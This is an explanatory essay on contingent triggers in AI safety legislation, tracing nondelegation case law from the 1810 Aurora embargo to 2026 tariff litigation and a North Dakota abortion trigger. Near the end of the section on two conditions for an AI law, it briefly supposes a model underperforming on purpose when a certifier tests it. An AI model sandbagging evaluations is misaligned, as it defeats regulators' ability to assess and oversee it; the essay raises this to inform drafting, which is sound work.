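# Contingent triggers in AI safety law: duties that start when an agency or technical body certifies a condition

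## What a contingent trigger is and why AI law might use one

A contingent trigger lets a legislature pass a legal duty that starts only after a named body finds that some condition holds. For example, a law could require each frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to commission an independent safety audit. The duty would start twelve months after a government agency certifies that some model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Developers would not have to do anything when the law passes, and the legislature would not have to vote again for the duty to take effect.

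Lawyers call such a statute contingent legislation. The law is complete on the day it passes, but its operation depends on a later event or finding. Congress used this device as early as 1810, when it made the revival of trade restrictions depend on how Britain and France treated American shipping. AI has renewed interest in it because the technology's abilities change faster than legislators can pass bills, and its worst dangers are still partly forecasts.

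### The parts of a trigger

In the invented law, the condition is a capability threshold, a level of ability in an AI model at which further duties apply. The agency is the certifier, which must determine whether the condition holds, and its official finding is the certificate. The trigger requires both the condition and the certificate, so a model that helps novices make weapons could be on sale for a year without any legal consequence if the agency has not tested it, or has tested it and cannot agree on the result. The lead time is the twelve months after the certificate, when developers look for auditors, who in turn look for staff.

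The example has no backstop date, a fixed day on which the duty starts even if nobody has certified the condition. Without one, an agency that never reaches a decision can prevent the duty from ever starting. But adding a backstop of January 2030 would change the law from "audits if models become dangerous" to "audits by 2030, and sooner if models become dangerous sooner", and some legislators who would vote for the conditional version would not vote for that.

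The example also lacks a revocation rule, which would establish whether the agency can withdraw its certificate and whether the duty then stops. Such a rule is essential for a condition that comes and goes, such as high unemployment. But a dangerous model does not become harmless because a year has passed, so revoking a capability certificate would mostly serve to correct a mistaken test.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, drafted a sample clause with several of these parts. They propose an "automatability trigger", under which a safety rule starts only when AI tools can do most of the work of complying with it. Their sample bill would fine anyone who exports the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of certain neural networks without authorisation. It covers models whose training compute cost more than $10 million and that either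 raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or cut the cost of doing so by 50%. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell which networks it covers, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per test. The numbers are placeholders. The lack of a backstop date is a bigger problem, because O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the dangerous capability might arrive before the cheap test does. The bill would then have no effect while the danger it was written to address was already present.

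### Thresholds, rulemaking and sunset clauses

A trigger is easily confused with a threshold that decides whom a law covers. O'Keefe and Frazier's bill has both, since a $10 million threshold determines which models it covers and the Secretary's finding determines whether it is in operation at all. Most of the numbers in existing AI law are coverage thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's transparency law SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶. When one company crosses such a threshold, its competitors' duties don't change, whereas in the invented law a certificate about one company's model starts the audit duty for every frontier developer.

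Under ordinary rulemaking power, an agency decides what people must do. A certifier decides only whether a condition is met, and the duty then follows in the words the legislature chose. A single verb can move a statute from one category to the other. If the invented law said that the agency "may" start the audits once a model crosses the threshold, the agency would have a choice about starting them rather than a duty to report the crossing. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticizes the EU AI Act's provisions for its own updating on this ground. It argues that because the drafters wrote "may" instead of "shall", a process that appears automatic is really "an option left to political convenience".

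Under a sunset clause, by contrast, the duty begins at once and lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Political inaction therefore ends the duty, whereas under a trigger it lets the duty begin. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre sceptical of early AI rules, calls for sunset provisions and mandatory periodic review in future AI regulation. A phase-in starts different parts of a law on different dates and depends only on the calendar.

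### Why a legislature may not give its power away

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to someone else. The usual justification, which goes back to John Locke, is that the people entrusted lawmaking to a particular body, and a body that holds a power on trust has no authority to pass it on. The doctrine also keeps lawmakers accountable, since voters can remove legislators who make a bad law but cannot remove agency staff, and legislators who could leave every hard choice to an agency would never have to answer for one. In practice, federal courts let Congress give agencies broad discretion if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. According to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the Supreme Court last struck down a statutory delegation under that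 test some 90 years ago.

A law whose start depends on a fact can be defended against the objection that it delegates legislative power, because the legislature has already chosen who must do what, and in which circumstances, and the certifier only reports that those circumstances have arrived. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1892, borrowing from a Pennsylvania decision which held that a legislature cannot delegate the making of a law but can delegate "a power to determine some fact or state of things" on which the law depends. The defense is stronger when the finding is more factual. An agency reports a fact when it certifies that a model scored above a stated mark on a stated test, but it makes a policy decision, and so does much of the legislature's work, when it certifies that AI now poses an unacceptable risk.

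### The case for triggers

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made an early and prominent version of the proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, calling for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". The requirements would relax if progress slowed. Part of the attraction is that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can vote for the same bill. Someone who thinks the danger is remote expects its duties not to start, and so gives up little by supporting it.

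The law professor Martin Skladany makes the fullest argument for putting contingent triggers into legislation in *Adaptive AI Laws*, published in the online Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. He wants legislatures to pass contingent laws now for many possible futures, with few of them taking effect at once. Besides triggers, he would use sliding scales, on which a duty tightens as models grow more powerful, and decision trees, which prescribe different responses to different outcomes. For example, one set of laws would bring in extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich if AI destroys jobs, while another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if employment grows. His suggestions for AI models include a ban on training them on human behavioural weaknesses, possibly taking effect when models reach a preset benchmark, and progressively tighter limits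 on who may use them for medical research. He considers AI companies' voluntary promises to add safeguards at certain capability levels inadequate because they bind only some companies, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is enough.

Skladany claims three benefits. Legislators can act before a problem becomes too large to stop, they have to think through what they would do in each scenario, and AI companies learn in advance how the law will respond to what they build. He adds that a legislature could always amend an adaptive law as events unfold. But that flexibility conflicts with the promise of stability, since a company cannot plan around a future duty that the legislature may rewrite before it starts.

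The proposal is also much stronger on some conditions than on others. Skladany's *Financial Times* op-ed, *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, suggests that many triggers could use reliable government data on matters such as income distribution, that designated agencies could monitor harder subjects such as mental health, and that courts could settle partisan disputes over whether a condition holds. He cites American state trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control as precedents. This seems workable for incomes, because statistical agencies already publish the figures, but there is no equivalent data series for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. The public could therefore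 conclude very little from the lack of a certificate, even though a certificate might deserve a fair amount of trust.

### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, start from the same uncertainty but focus on preparing government. They think there is a real possibility that AI will transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form this will take. Because a government needs years to build the competence to oversee such a change, they argue that it should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on being ready. The measures they recommend include reporting and transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and the hiring of technical experts. They regard the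 burden on industry as trivial. They estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

Their objection to early substantive rules is that governments predict technology badly. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of that statute obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The condition in a dormant AI statute could become outdated in the same way, perhaps before the statute ever applied to anyone.

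Still, Winter and Bullock list conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs, among the promising ways to make AI regulation flexible. They disagree with Skladany about whether the legislature should decide now what the future duties will be. Skladany would have it do so for a very wide range of outcomes and rely on later amendment to fix mistakes. Winter and Bullock would mostly have it enact ways to gather information and respond, and leave the substantive rules until more is known. The two sides would barely disagree about the invented audit duty, since Winter and Bullock want audits anyway once reporting and transparency rules are working. They would disagree sharply about a law that banned the release of certain models upon certification.

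Winter and Bullock have the stronger argument on amendment, because regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place. They point out that in 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. But this also counts against their position, since a Congress that rarely legislates may not write the substantive rules when they are needed. The alternative is to let an agency write them. Winter and Bullock favour this for definitions such as "frontier model", but concede that it can be constitutionally problematic when the questions are large enough. A trigger avoids some of that difficulty because the legislature has already voted on the duty. It still requires the agency capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build, since an agency without testers or access to models has no basis for certifying anything.

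### Acting now, or waiting

Some people reject the premise that a usable signal will come. In *The Closing Window*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide to. He finds no reliable indicator that would warn them before the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked AI chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Control is also hard to regain once a model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it, and no government can verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

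This is a serious problem for the invented law, because its condition is that a dangerous model already exists and its duty begins a year later. The problem is worse if the duty is a ban on training such models, which would come too late, than if it is an audit, which is still useful once the model exists. A legislature could set the condition well below the dangerous level, and Bengio and colleagues say that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins. But the lower the condition is set, the more the trigger resembles a rule that applies at once. The measures Barnett wants immediately are preparatory and don't include a halt: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, mandatory reporting of capabilities, whistleblower protection, and diplomacy with China. Winter and Bullock also want some of these.

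The case for waiting borrows from finance. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, treats the power to regulate as a real option, a right to act later without an obligation to do so. Acting today uses the option up, and the longer regulators hold it the more they learn about where problems arise. He adds that waiting does not leave a vacuum, since consumer protection, product recall and discrimination law already apply to AI, along with more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, agree that "time is not of the essence" and that good policy comes from experience. (This is the same Frazier who co-wrote the automatability proposal, so a preference for waiting need not rule out a trigger.)

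A contingent law keeps only part of Rinehart's option. No duty binds until the condition holds, but the legislature has already committed itself to a particular response, and it must pass a new law to act on anything it learns in the meantime. Still, the option to wait has value only if the legislature can act in time. Someone who expects Congress to respond within months of clear evidence should prefer to wait, but Congress's output of 27 laws in a year is a reason to enact the response beforehand.

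Policymakers can also plan conditional responses without enacting them. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that highly committal policy needs strong evidence of risk. They ask researchers and policymakers for a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as specific model capabilities, to candidate policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls the milestones towards this blueprint "unworkably vague" because it is unclear what would count as reaching them. The drafter of a contingent statute has to be more specific, because the bill must name a condition and say who will certify it.

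## Embargoes and tariffs: how the Supreme Court came to accept contingent laws

The Supreme Court's *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813) concerned a statute of 1 May 1810 in which Congress named both a condition and a certifier. Britain and France were at war, and each had issued edicts under which it seized neutral ships that traded with the other. An American ban on imports from both countries expired on the date of the statute, which set the terms for reviving it. If either country revoked or changed its edicts before 3 March 1811, so that they ceased to "violate the neutral commerce of the United States", the President was to declare the fact by proclamation. If the other country did not do the same within three months, the ban would revive against that country alone.

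The three months were a lead time. If neither country had acted by the March date, the offer lapsed and the ban was not revived, whereas a backstop date would have brought the ban into force anyway. The revival also depended on the other country's failure to follow, and Congress did not say who should certify that failure.

### The French assurance

Napoleon had an interest in meeting the condition, or seeming to, because American merchants would then have to stop importing British goods. On 5 August 1810 his foreign minister, Champagny, wrote to the American minister in Paris that the Berlin and Milan decrees, the main French edicts against neutral trade, "are revoked" and would cease to have effect after 1 November. But the letter added that this was on the understanding that Britain would withdraw its own orders and its principles of blockade, or that the United States would make Britain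 respect American rights. The statute required France to act first, but the letter let Napoleon claim that he was still waiting for the Americans.

On 2 November, President Madison announced in *Proclamation—Suspension of Prohibition of Trade with France* that the edicts had "been so revoked" that they no longer violated American commerce. The only ground he gave was that this had been "officially made known to this Government". He could not cite a French decree of revocation, because Napoleon had not issued one.

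The naval historian Alfred Thayer Mahan, in *Sea Power in its Relations to the War of 1812*, compared the letter with Napoleon's private memoranda. On 31 July Napoleon wrote that a formal decree "would cause disturbance and would not fulfil my aim". Mahan concluded that he wanted to keep the old decrees in reserve, so that he could call them revoked or not as it suited him. On 1 December, a month after the decrees had supposedly lapsed, French officials seized an American ship at Bordeaux under them. The French government then told its prize court to hold that ship, and any others in the same position, until after 2 February 1811, when the American ban on British goods was due to begin. The statute required the edicts to have already stopped harming American trade, so Madison's certificate was false, or at best three months early, even though Napoleon may well have meant to keep his side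 of the bargain after February.

Madison was partly deceived, but he also had his own reason to want the condition met. He hoped, as he told Jefferson, to contend with only one of the two powers at a time. His government had told France that he would not issue the proclamation if France confiscated the American property it had recently seized and refused to return it. France refused, and he issued the proclamation anyway. Both Madison and France, whose conduct he was judging, wanted the condition certified, and Congress had given no role to anyone who might have asked to see the decree of revocation.

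Doubts about the letter soon reached Congress. According to *Sea Power in its Relations to the War of 1812*, the administration's supporters expected importers to dispute in the Supreme Court whether France had really revoked anything. Congress therefore abandoned its trigger after four months and passed a new act, which Madison signed on 2 March 1811, imposing the ban on Britain outright. The member who introduced it argued that Congress should not "turn over to judicial tribunals the decision of the question".

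### The cargo in court

The new act came too late for the *Aurora*, whose cargo the government had seized at New Orleans on 20 February. The brig had cleared out of Liverpool on 11 December and sailed on the 16th. News of the proclamation reached the port on the 13th, when only 51 days of the three-month lead time remained, and the voyage took at least 48. Until the last of those days, nobody could be sure the ban would take effect, because Britain could still prevent it by revoking its own orders.

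Joseph Ingersoll, the lawyer for the cargo's claimant, Robert Burnside, complained about this lack of notice. He also argued more broadly that Congress could not transfer legislative power to the President, and that making a law's revival depend on a proclamation gave the proclamation the force of law. John Law, for the government, answered that Congress had only prescribed what evidence would count as proof of a fact.

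The government won. Justice Johnson, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the delegation argument in two sentences. He saw no sufficient reason why Congress should not revive the ban "either expressly or conditionally, as their judgment should direct". He also rejected the argument about notice, holding that the ban had full force from 2 February. The act of March 1811 exempted American-owned goods carried in American-owned ships that left Britain before that date, but Burnside lost the goods because he could not prove that they belonged to an American.

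For such a famous precedent, the opinion contains very little reasoning. Johnson neither adopted Law's point about evidence nor explained how much Congress could leave to a President. Nor did he ask whether France had in fact revoked its decrees, so a false certificate took a man's property without any judge examining it. (Later courts have sometimes been willing to look behind a finding.)

### When a judgment counts as a fact

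The Court gave a fuller explanation in a tariff dispute. In 1890 Congress let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides into the country free of duty, but it wanted leverage over the countries that sold them. From 1892, whenever the President deemed one of those countries' duties on American products "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend free entry for these goods from that country for as long as he thought just. Congress fixed in advance the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee and ten cents on tea.

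Importers argued that the section transferred legislative power to the President, but the Supreme Court upheld it in Field v. Clark (1892). The Court reasoned that Congress itself had decided that the suspension should happen and what duties would then apply. It called the President "the mere agent of the law-making department". He had to issue the proclamation once he found that the condition was met, and he had discretion only over how long the suspension lasted. The Court also cited statutes dating back to 1794 that had given presidents comparable powers over trade.

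Justice Lamar, joined by Chief Justice Fuller, thought the section unconstitutional, but he agreed with the judgment because the rest of the tariff could stand without it. He accepted the law of 1810, under which the President ascertained "an event defined in the act". He thought the 1890 law was different because a President who decides whether a foreign duty is unreasonable is making trade policy. The majority replied by reading "deemed" as "found", but that reading does not turn an opinion into a fact. Lamar's argument about the wording is stronger, but the history favors the majority, since the 1794 law let the President impose an embargo whenever, "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require".

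In J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States (1928), the finding determined the size of a tariff as well as when it began. Congress had told the President to investigate production costs at home and abroad and to adjust tariffs by up to 50% to equalise the difference. President Coolidge raised the tariff on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. Chief Justice Taft upheld the law, reasoning that if Congress cannot conveniently say when a law should take effect because that depends on future conditions, it may leave the timing to the executive. His opinion also introduced the phrase "intelligible principle", a standard that equalising costs met. This standard later became the general test for every kind of delegation, including those without triggers.

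### Hot oil and tobacco

The Court found a limit in Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan (1935). Congress had authorised the President to prohibit the interstate transport of "hot oil", meaning petroleum that producers had extracted or withdrawn from storage in excess of state quotas. This threshold defined what the law covered precisely enough, but Congress set no condition to trigger the ban. President Roosevelt could impose it at any time, or never, without first making any finding. The Court struck the provision down because Congress had set no policy or standard for that choice.

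Later in 1935, in a case about kosher poultry butchers, the Court also struck down a law that let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries.

The Court continued to uphold contingent laws during this period. The statute in Currin v. Wallace (1939) let the Secretary of Agriculture require federal inspection of tobacco at an auction market only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum agreed. Warehouse owners and auctioneers objected that Congress had handed its power to the growers. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had written the regulation itself and that a favourable vote was only one of the conditions for applying it.

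This goes further than the tariff cases, because the growers said whether they wanted the rule instead of certifying a fact. It probably helped that inspection was meant to protect the growers, while the objectors ran the markets. State courts had struggled with similar laws for decades. In a note to the *Aurora* report, a nineteenth-century editor called those courts' decisions on statutes put to a popular vote "utterly irreconcilable".

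### Gorsuch's stricter test

The modern dispute is over how much delegation the words "intelligible principle" should permit. In Gundy v. United States, the Supreme Court (2019) upheld a federal law on the registration of sex offenders. For the half-million people convicted before the law passed, Congress had said little more than that the Attorney General "shall have the authority to specify the applicability" of its requirements. Four justices upheld this clause by reading it as an instruction to register those people as far as feasible. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would support rethinking the Court's approach if a majority were willing.

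Justice Gorsuch dissented, with Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. In his account, lawyers dug up Taft's passing phrase two decades later and turned it into a test that permits almost anything. He would return to three kinds of delegation that he considers traditional:

- Congress makes the policy decisions and lets another branch "fill up the details".
- Congress prescribes a rule for private conduct and makes its application depend on executive fact-finding.
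- Congress gives another branch discretion over matters that already fall partly within that branch's own constitutional powers, such as foreign affairs for the President.

Contingent legislation belongs to the fact-finding category. Gorsuch's main example is the *Aurora*, but he concedes that the 1810 law in that case may belong under foreign affairs instead. This concession is awkward for anyone drafting a domestic AI law, because *Field* and *Hampton* also concerned foreign trade. His other example is more useful because it is domestic. Congress had made the construction of the Brooklyn Bridge depend on the Secretary of War finding that the bridge would not interfere with navigation on the East River, and in 1883 the Court held that Congress had given up none of its authority by doing so.

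Gorsuch tests a statute's validity by asking whether the executive's only job is to find facts, and whether Congress has set out which facts to consider and the criteria for measuring them. Most importantly, he asks whether Congress made the policy judgments. He thinks the Hampton tariff arguably passes. The President may have had to do intricate calculations, but Congress had listed the relevant costs and given interested parties a way to submit evidence. He thinks the hot-oil law and the sex-offender clause both fail.

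Gorsuch also describes how Congress could have written that clause as a conditional law. Congress could have required every earlier offender to register and let the Attorney General exempt those who posed no "imminent hazard to the public safety", with criteria such as the time since the last offence. That standard is not purely factual. Gorsuch took it from a drug law that the Court had upheld in 1991. Under that law, the Attorney General had to consider a drug's history and pattern of abuse, the scale of that abuse and the risk to public health before temporarily banning it. So even the strict view seems to allow some judgment, if Congress lists what the official must consider. Gorsuch is much less tolerant of the word "feasible", which he notes could mean technologically, economically, administratively or even politically feasible.

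### The present law

Six years later, in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), the Court declined to adopt the stricter view. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications carriers must pay into it, and the Commission had set their contribution for the first quarter of 2022 at 25.2% of projected revenue. Congress had told the Commission to collect what was "sufficient", without specifying a rate or a cap. The group Consumers' Research argued that these payments were taxes, and that a tax law needs a numerical limit.

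By six votes to three, the Court rejected that argument and applied the usual test, under which Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, so the Commission may raise neither less nor more than the programme needs. The ceiling constrains the Commission because Congress also specified whom the subsidies are for and which services qualify. Those services must be essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers.

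Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately to defend the test. He thought other recent doctrines had already eased many worries about broad delegation, since courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes and now require clear authority from Congress before agencies decide the biggest questions. Justice Jackson, concurring, doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating to private parties. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that Congress had given away its power to tax.

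The majority did apply a rule on private parties, and the result matters for any law that relies on outside technical experts. The Commission had put a private non-profit company in charge of the fund's daily business. Each quarter the company projects the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue estimates, and those figures determine the contribution rate. In 1936 the Supreme Court had struck down a law that let certain coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry, but in 1940 it had allowed private parties to make recommendations that an agency could approve, reject or change. The majority held that the company's role was permitted because the Commission appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its projections before they take effect.

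By the same reasoning, a private laboratory could test AI models on behalf of a federal certifier, provided that the agency could correct or refuse the results. A clause under which the laboratory's own report started the duty would be far riskier, especially if a competitor of the developers owned the laboratory. (Rules on who may appoint and dismiss such experts are a further hurdle.)

The stricter view still has three votes and might gain more, so a drafter has reason to ask how much it would forbid. The Gundy plurality warned that if the sex-offender clause was invalid, then "most of Government is unconstitutional". Phillips (2021), in *Slaying "Leviathan" (or Not)*, tested this by applying Gorsuch's three categories to two statutes that critics had attacked even under the lenient test. One lets the Food and Drug Administration extend tobacco regulation to products it "deems" covered.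 The other lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. He concluded that both would probably survive.

Phillips chose doubtful statutes, which makes this result more telling than easy cases would have. But he examined only two, and he admits that they are an imperfect proxy for modern government. The import law is also easier to defend because it is close to foreign affairs. The tobacco law looks a lot like the sex-offender clause, and a strict judge could plausibly decide it the other way. Phillips's forecast about the Court has held up less well. He counted five likely votes for Gorsuch's position, but two of those five, Roberts and Kavanaugh, joined Kagan's opinion in 2025.

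### Two conditions for an AI law

Suppose Congress required frontier developers to commission safety audits and had to choose what would start the duty. It could choose a certifier's finding that a model has passed a specified test, for instance by raising untrained people's success at a defined laboratory task by a stated amount, or a certifier's finding that "AI poses unacceptable risk".

Both would probably survive under present law. The second would need some surrounding guidance about which risks Congress had in mind, but the Court requires little. In 2001 it upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". Field also helps, since "unacceptable" is no vaguer than "unreasonable".

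Gorsuch's questions have very different answers for the two conditions. With the specified test, Congress has already made the policy judgment by deciding how much help with a dangerous task the public should tolerate before audits begin, and a court can check the certificate against the test results. With "unacceptable risk", the certifier has to decide which harms count, how likely they must be and what benefits would justify them. Two honest certifiers with the same evidence could disagree, and a judge would have no standard for deciding which was wrong. Congress could improve this condition by listing factors, as it did in the drug law, but the agency would still make the decisive judgment.

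The first condition is safer only if Congress specifies the test. If the bill referred to "a test that the agency considers appropriate", the agency could start or prevent the duty through its choice of questions and pass mark, and so would again be making the policy judgment. Since a test written into a statute can quickly go out of date, Congress could compromise by fixing the ability to be tested and the pass mark, and letting the agency design the trial. The agency's part could then count as filling up the details. The bill should also say that the agency "shall" run the trial at set intervals and certify the result, so that it does not have the discretion Roosevelt had over hot oil.

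Even so, a certificate can be false. Napoleon faked the very condition that Lamar praised as a properly defined event. Napoleon wanted the certificate, but most AI developers would want to avoid one, so the more likely manipulation is a model that underperforms when the certifier tests it. A drafter can reduce that risk by giving the certifier its own access to the model, so it need not rely on a letter from the developer.

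## A tariff and an abortion ban: when courts reject the finding

The Supreme Court upheld a seizure that depended on Madison's proclamation of 1810, even though the proclamation was false. Courts have rejected two recent findings that had more basis in fact. In 2026 a trade court accepted the economic figures President Trump used to justify a tariff, but two of its three judges held that the figures measured the wrong thing. In 2022 North Dakota's attorney general certified the effect of an actual Supreme Court decision, but a state judge held that he had acted too early. In both cases the judges left the trigger in place and rejected the way an official had used it.

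### The surcharge of 2026

Under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, the President must restrict imports when "fundamental international payments problems" require it "to deal with large and serious United States balance-of-payments deficits". The duty also applies if those problems require restrictions because a significant fall in the dollar is imminent or because the United States needs to work with other countries on an international payments imbalance. The President can impose a surcharge of up to 15%, quotas or both, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends them. He may decline to act if he decides that restrictions would harm the national interest and tells Congress so.

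Congress wrote this section after President Nixon put a 10% surcharge on imports in 1971. Government lawyers later had to defend the surcharge under a wartime statute of 1917, and customs judges struck it down. While the appeal was pending, Congress passed this narrower power, with its own condition and time limit. No president used it to restrict imports for about fifty years.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in Learning Resources v. Trump that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. The same day he signed a proclamation under Section 122, putting 10% on most imports from 24 February to 24 July. He wrote that his advisers had found a large and serious deficit by every method they studied. The figures he gave included a goods trade deficit of about $1.2 trillion and a current account deficit of 4% of GDP in 2024. (The current account covers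 trade in goods and services, cross-border income and transfers.)

A country's overall balance of payments always comes to zero, because dollars that leave to buy foreign goods come back to buy American assets, and the accounts record both. A "deficit" can therefore exist only in part of the accounts, and Congress did not specify in Section 122 which part it meant. According to TaxProf Blog's *Section 122 tariffs ruled unlawful* (2026), commentators split over the tariff as soon as Trump announced it, and some thought there was no deficit of the required kind.

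### What the words meant in 1974

Twenty-four states and two companies, a spice importer and a toy maker, sued in March. They argued that these deficits cannot occur now that the dollar floats freely against other currencies. The government answered that the current account was the right modern measure. On 7 May, in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *The State of Oregon v. United States* (2026), Judges Barnett and Kelly accepted neither position. They held that "balance-of-payments deficits" was a technical term, that it kept the meaning Congress gave it in 1974, and that Congress then had these measures in mind:

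- The liquidity balance tracked changes in the government's reserves and in the country's short-term debts to all foreigners.
- The official settlements balance tracked changes in reserves and in debts to foreign official bodies.
- The basic balance added long-term capital flows to the current account.

Trump had cited none of them and had measured something else instead, so the two judges held the proclamation invalid. They took every factual statement in it as true and agreed that it was up to him to decide whether a deficit was "large and serious."

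They relied mainly on the act's drafting history. An early bill had defined a serious deficit by official settlements or the basic balance, measured over four consecutive quarters. Congress dropped that definition, but the Senate committee's report on the final bill included a table with figures for all three measures under the heading "Balance of payments". Barnett and Kelly also reasoned that some part of the accounts is nearly always in deficit, so a President who could choose which part to count could always meet the condition. On that reading, the section would lack the intelligible principle that the Constitution requires.

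One problem with their reading is that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles these statistics, no longer publishes everything needed to reproduce the basic balance. Government lawyers also conceded at the hearing that economists no longer treat that measure or the liquidity balance as relevant. The majority replied that whether anyone could measure such deficits today was "not our concern", and that the section's other two conditions would still work.

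Judge Stanceu dissented. He thought Congress had declined to fix a method when it deleted the definition, and he cited a House committee report that expected "an element of judgment on the part of the President". The table in the Senate report is on page 8, where it illustrates how American trade was doing, while the discussion of Section 122 starts on page 87. Another 1974 committee document listed the current account itself under "U.S. Balance of Payments Trends". Stanceu objected to a reading "frozen in time", under which statisticians could in effect repeal the condition by changing their methods. He also noted that the basic balance includes the current account, so a current account deficit this large would very probably have produced a basic balance deficit too.

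Stanceu has the better argument on the history. A table heading is weak evidence that Congress wanted only those measures, particularly after it had removed two of them from the bill's text. But the majority's worry about a President who picks his own account is serious, and Stanceu answers it only in passing, by suggesting that a court might limit the President to accepted methods. That limit seems better than either side's position, although it might well have saved the tariff. Stanceu did not vote to uphold the tariff. He wanted the parties to argue about the 1974 reading first because he thought none of them had proposed it.

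### The appeal

In *The State of Washington v. United States* (2026), dated 20 May, the U.S. Court of International Trade refused to suspend its ruling. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, suspended it on 11 June in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2026). The appeals judges wrote that the 1974 reading "may be incorrect" and that the drafting history gave ample support to the government's broader one. They were not persuaded that a broader reading would raise a delegation problem, since the section already limits the President's power. But they gave no interpretation of their own, and their order does not bind the judges who will decide the appeal.

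The surcharge then ran its full 150 days and expired. Two companies were still asking the Federal Circuit to preserve the May ruling in Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*. A company blog that tracks the case, Strixsmart's *Section 122 refund status* (2026), found no decision on the merits in the court's listings as of 8 September. The question apparently remains open, because on 2 December importers filed a proposed class action to preserve their claims to refunds. The government still holds more than $31 billion from the surcharge, according to the complaint described by James (2026), in *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*

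### A certificate four weeks early

North Dakota's legislature passed a ban on nearly all abortions in 2007, when the US Constitution still prevented the state from enforcing one. The ban was to start 30 days after the state's attorney general certified that a Supreme Court judgment had made it enforceable. The Court overruled its earlier decisions in Dobbs on 24 June 2022. Attorney General Drew Wrigley issued his certificate on 28 June, so the ban was due to start on 28 July.

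The Supreme Court publishes its opinion on the day it announces a decision and issues a separate certified judgment some weeks later. In Dobbs it issued the judgment on 26 July. The state's only abortion clinic had sued on 6 July, arguing among other things that Wrigley had certified a judgment that did not yet exist. Judge Bruce Romanick agreed and blocked the ban on 27 July, the day before it was due to start, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Access Independent Health Services, Inc. v. Wrigley*.

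The judgment was issued the day before Romanick ruled, so the condition was true by then, but a certificate issued four weeks earlier was still invalid. The timing mattered because the 30 days were the clinic's lead time and the legislature had chosen when they should begin, even though nobody doubted in June what the judgment would contain. Wrigley certified again after the judgment, and his mistake delayed the ban's start date by about a month, to 26 August.

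On 25 August Romanick blocked the ban again, this time because of the harm it would do if it took effect while the case continued. The certificate no longer mattered much because the dispute had moved to the state constitution. In March 2023 the North Dakota Supreme Court left the ban blocked on constitutional grounds. A month later the governor signed a new law to replace it, so the 2007 ban never took effect. The clinic had meanwhile set up a facility across the border in Minnesota.

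No court examined whether the state constitution allowed the ban until it was fifteen years old and weeks from taking effect. An AI duty with a distant trigger could likewise face its first constitutional challenge just when the danger has arrived and the government most needs the duty to work. A long lead time between the trigger and the duty would help, because judges could hear the case before anyone had to comply. The twelve months in the invented audit law would allow a trial court to rule, though perhaps not an appeal court.

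### Meaning, evidence and procedure

Judges review some parts of a finding much more strictly than others, and they are strictest about what the statute means. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide this for themselves, even when the statute is ambiguous, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Barnett and Kelly relied on that decision when they interpreted Section 122. They also cited an older, more deferential standard for presidents, under which a court asks whether the President has clearly misconstrued the statute, but they did not explain how the two fit together. The choice of standard could decide the appeal, because three appeal judges found the President's reading persuasive, which makes it hard to call a clear misconstruction.

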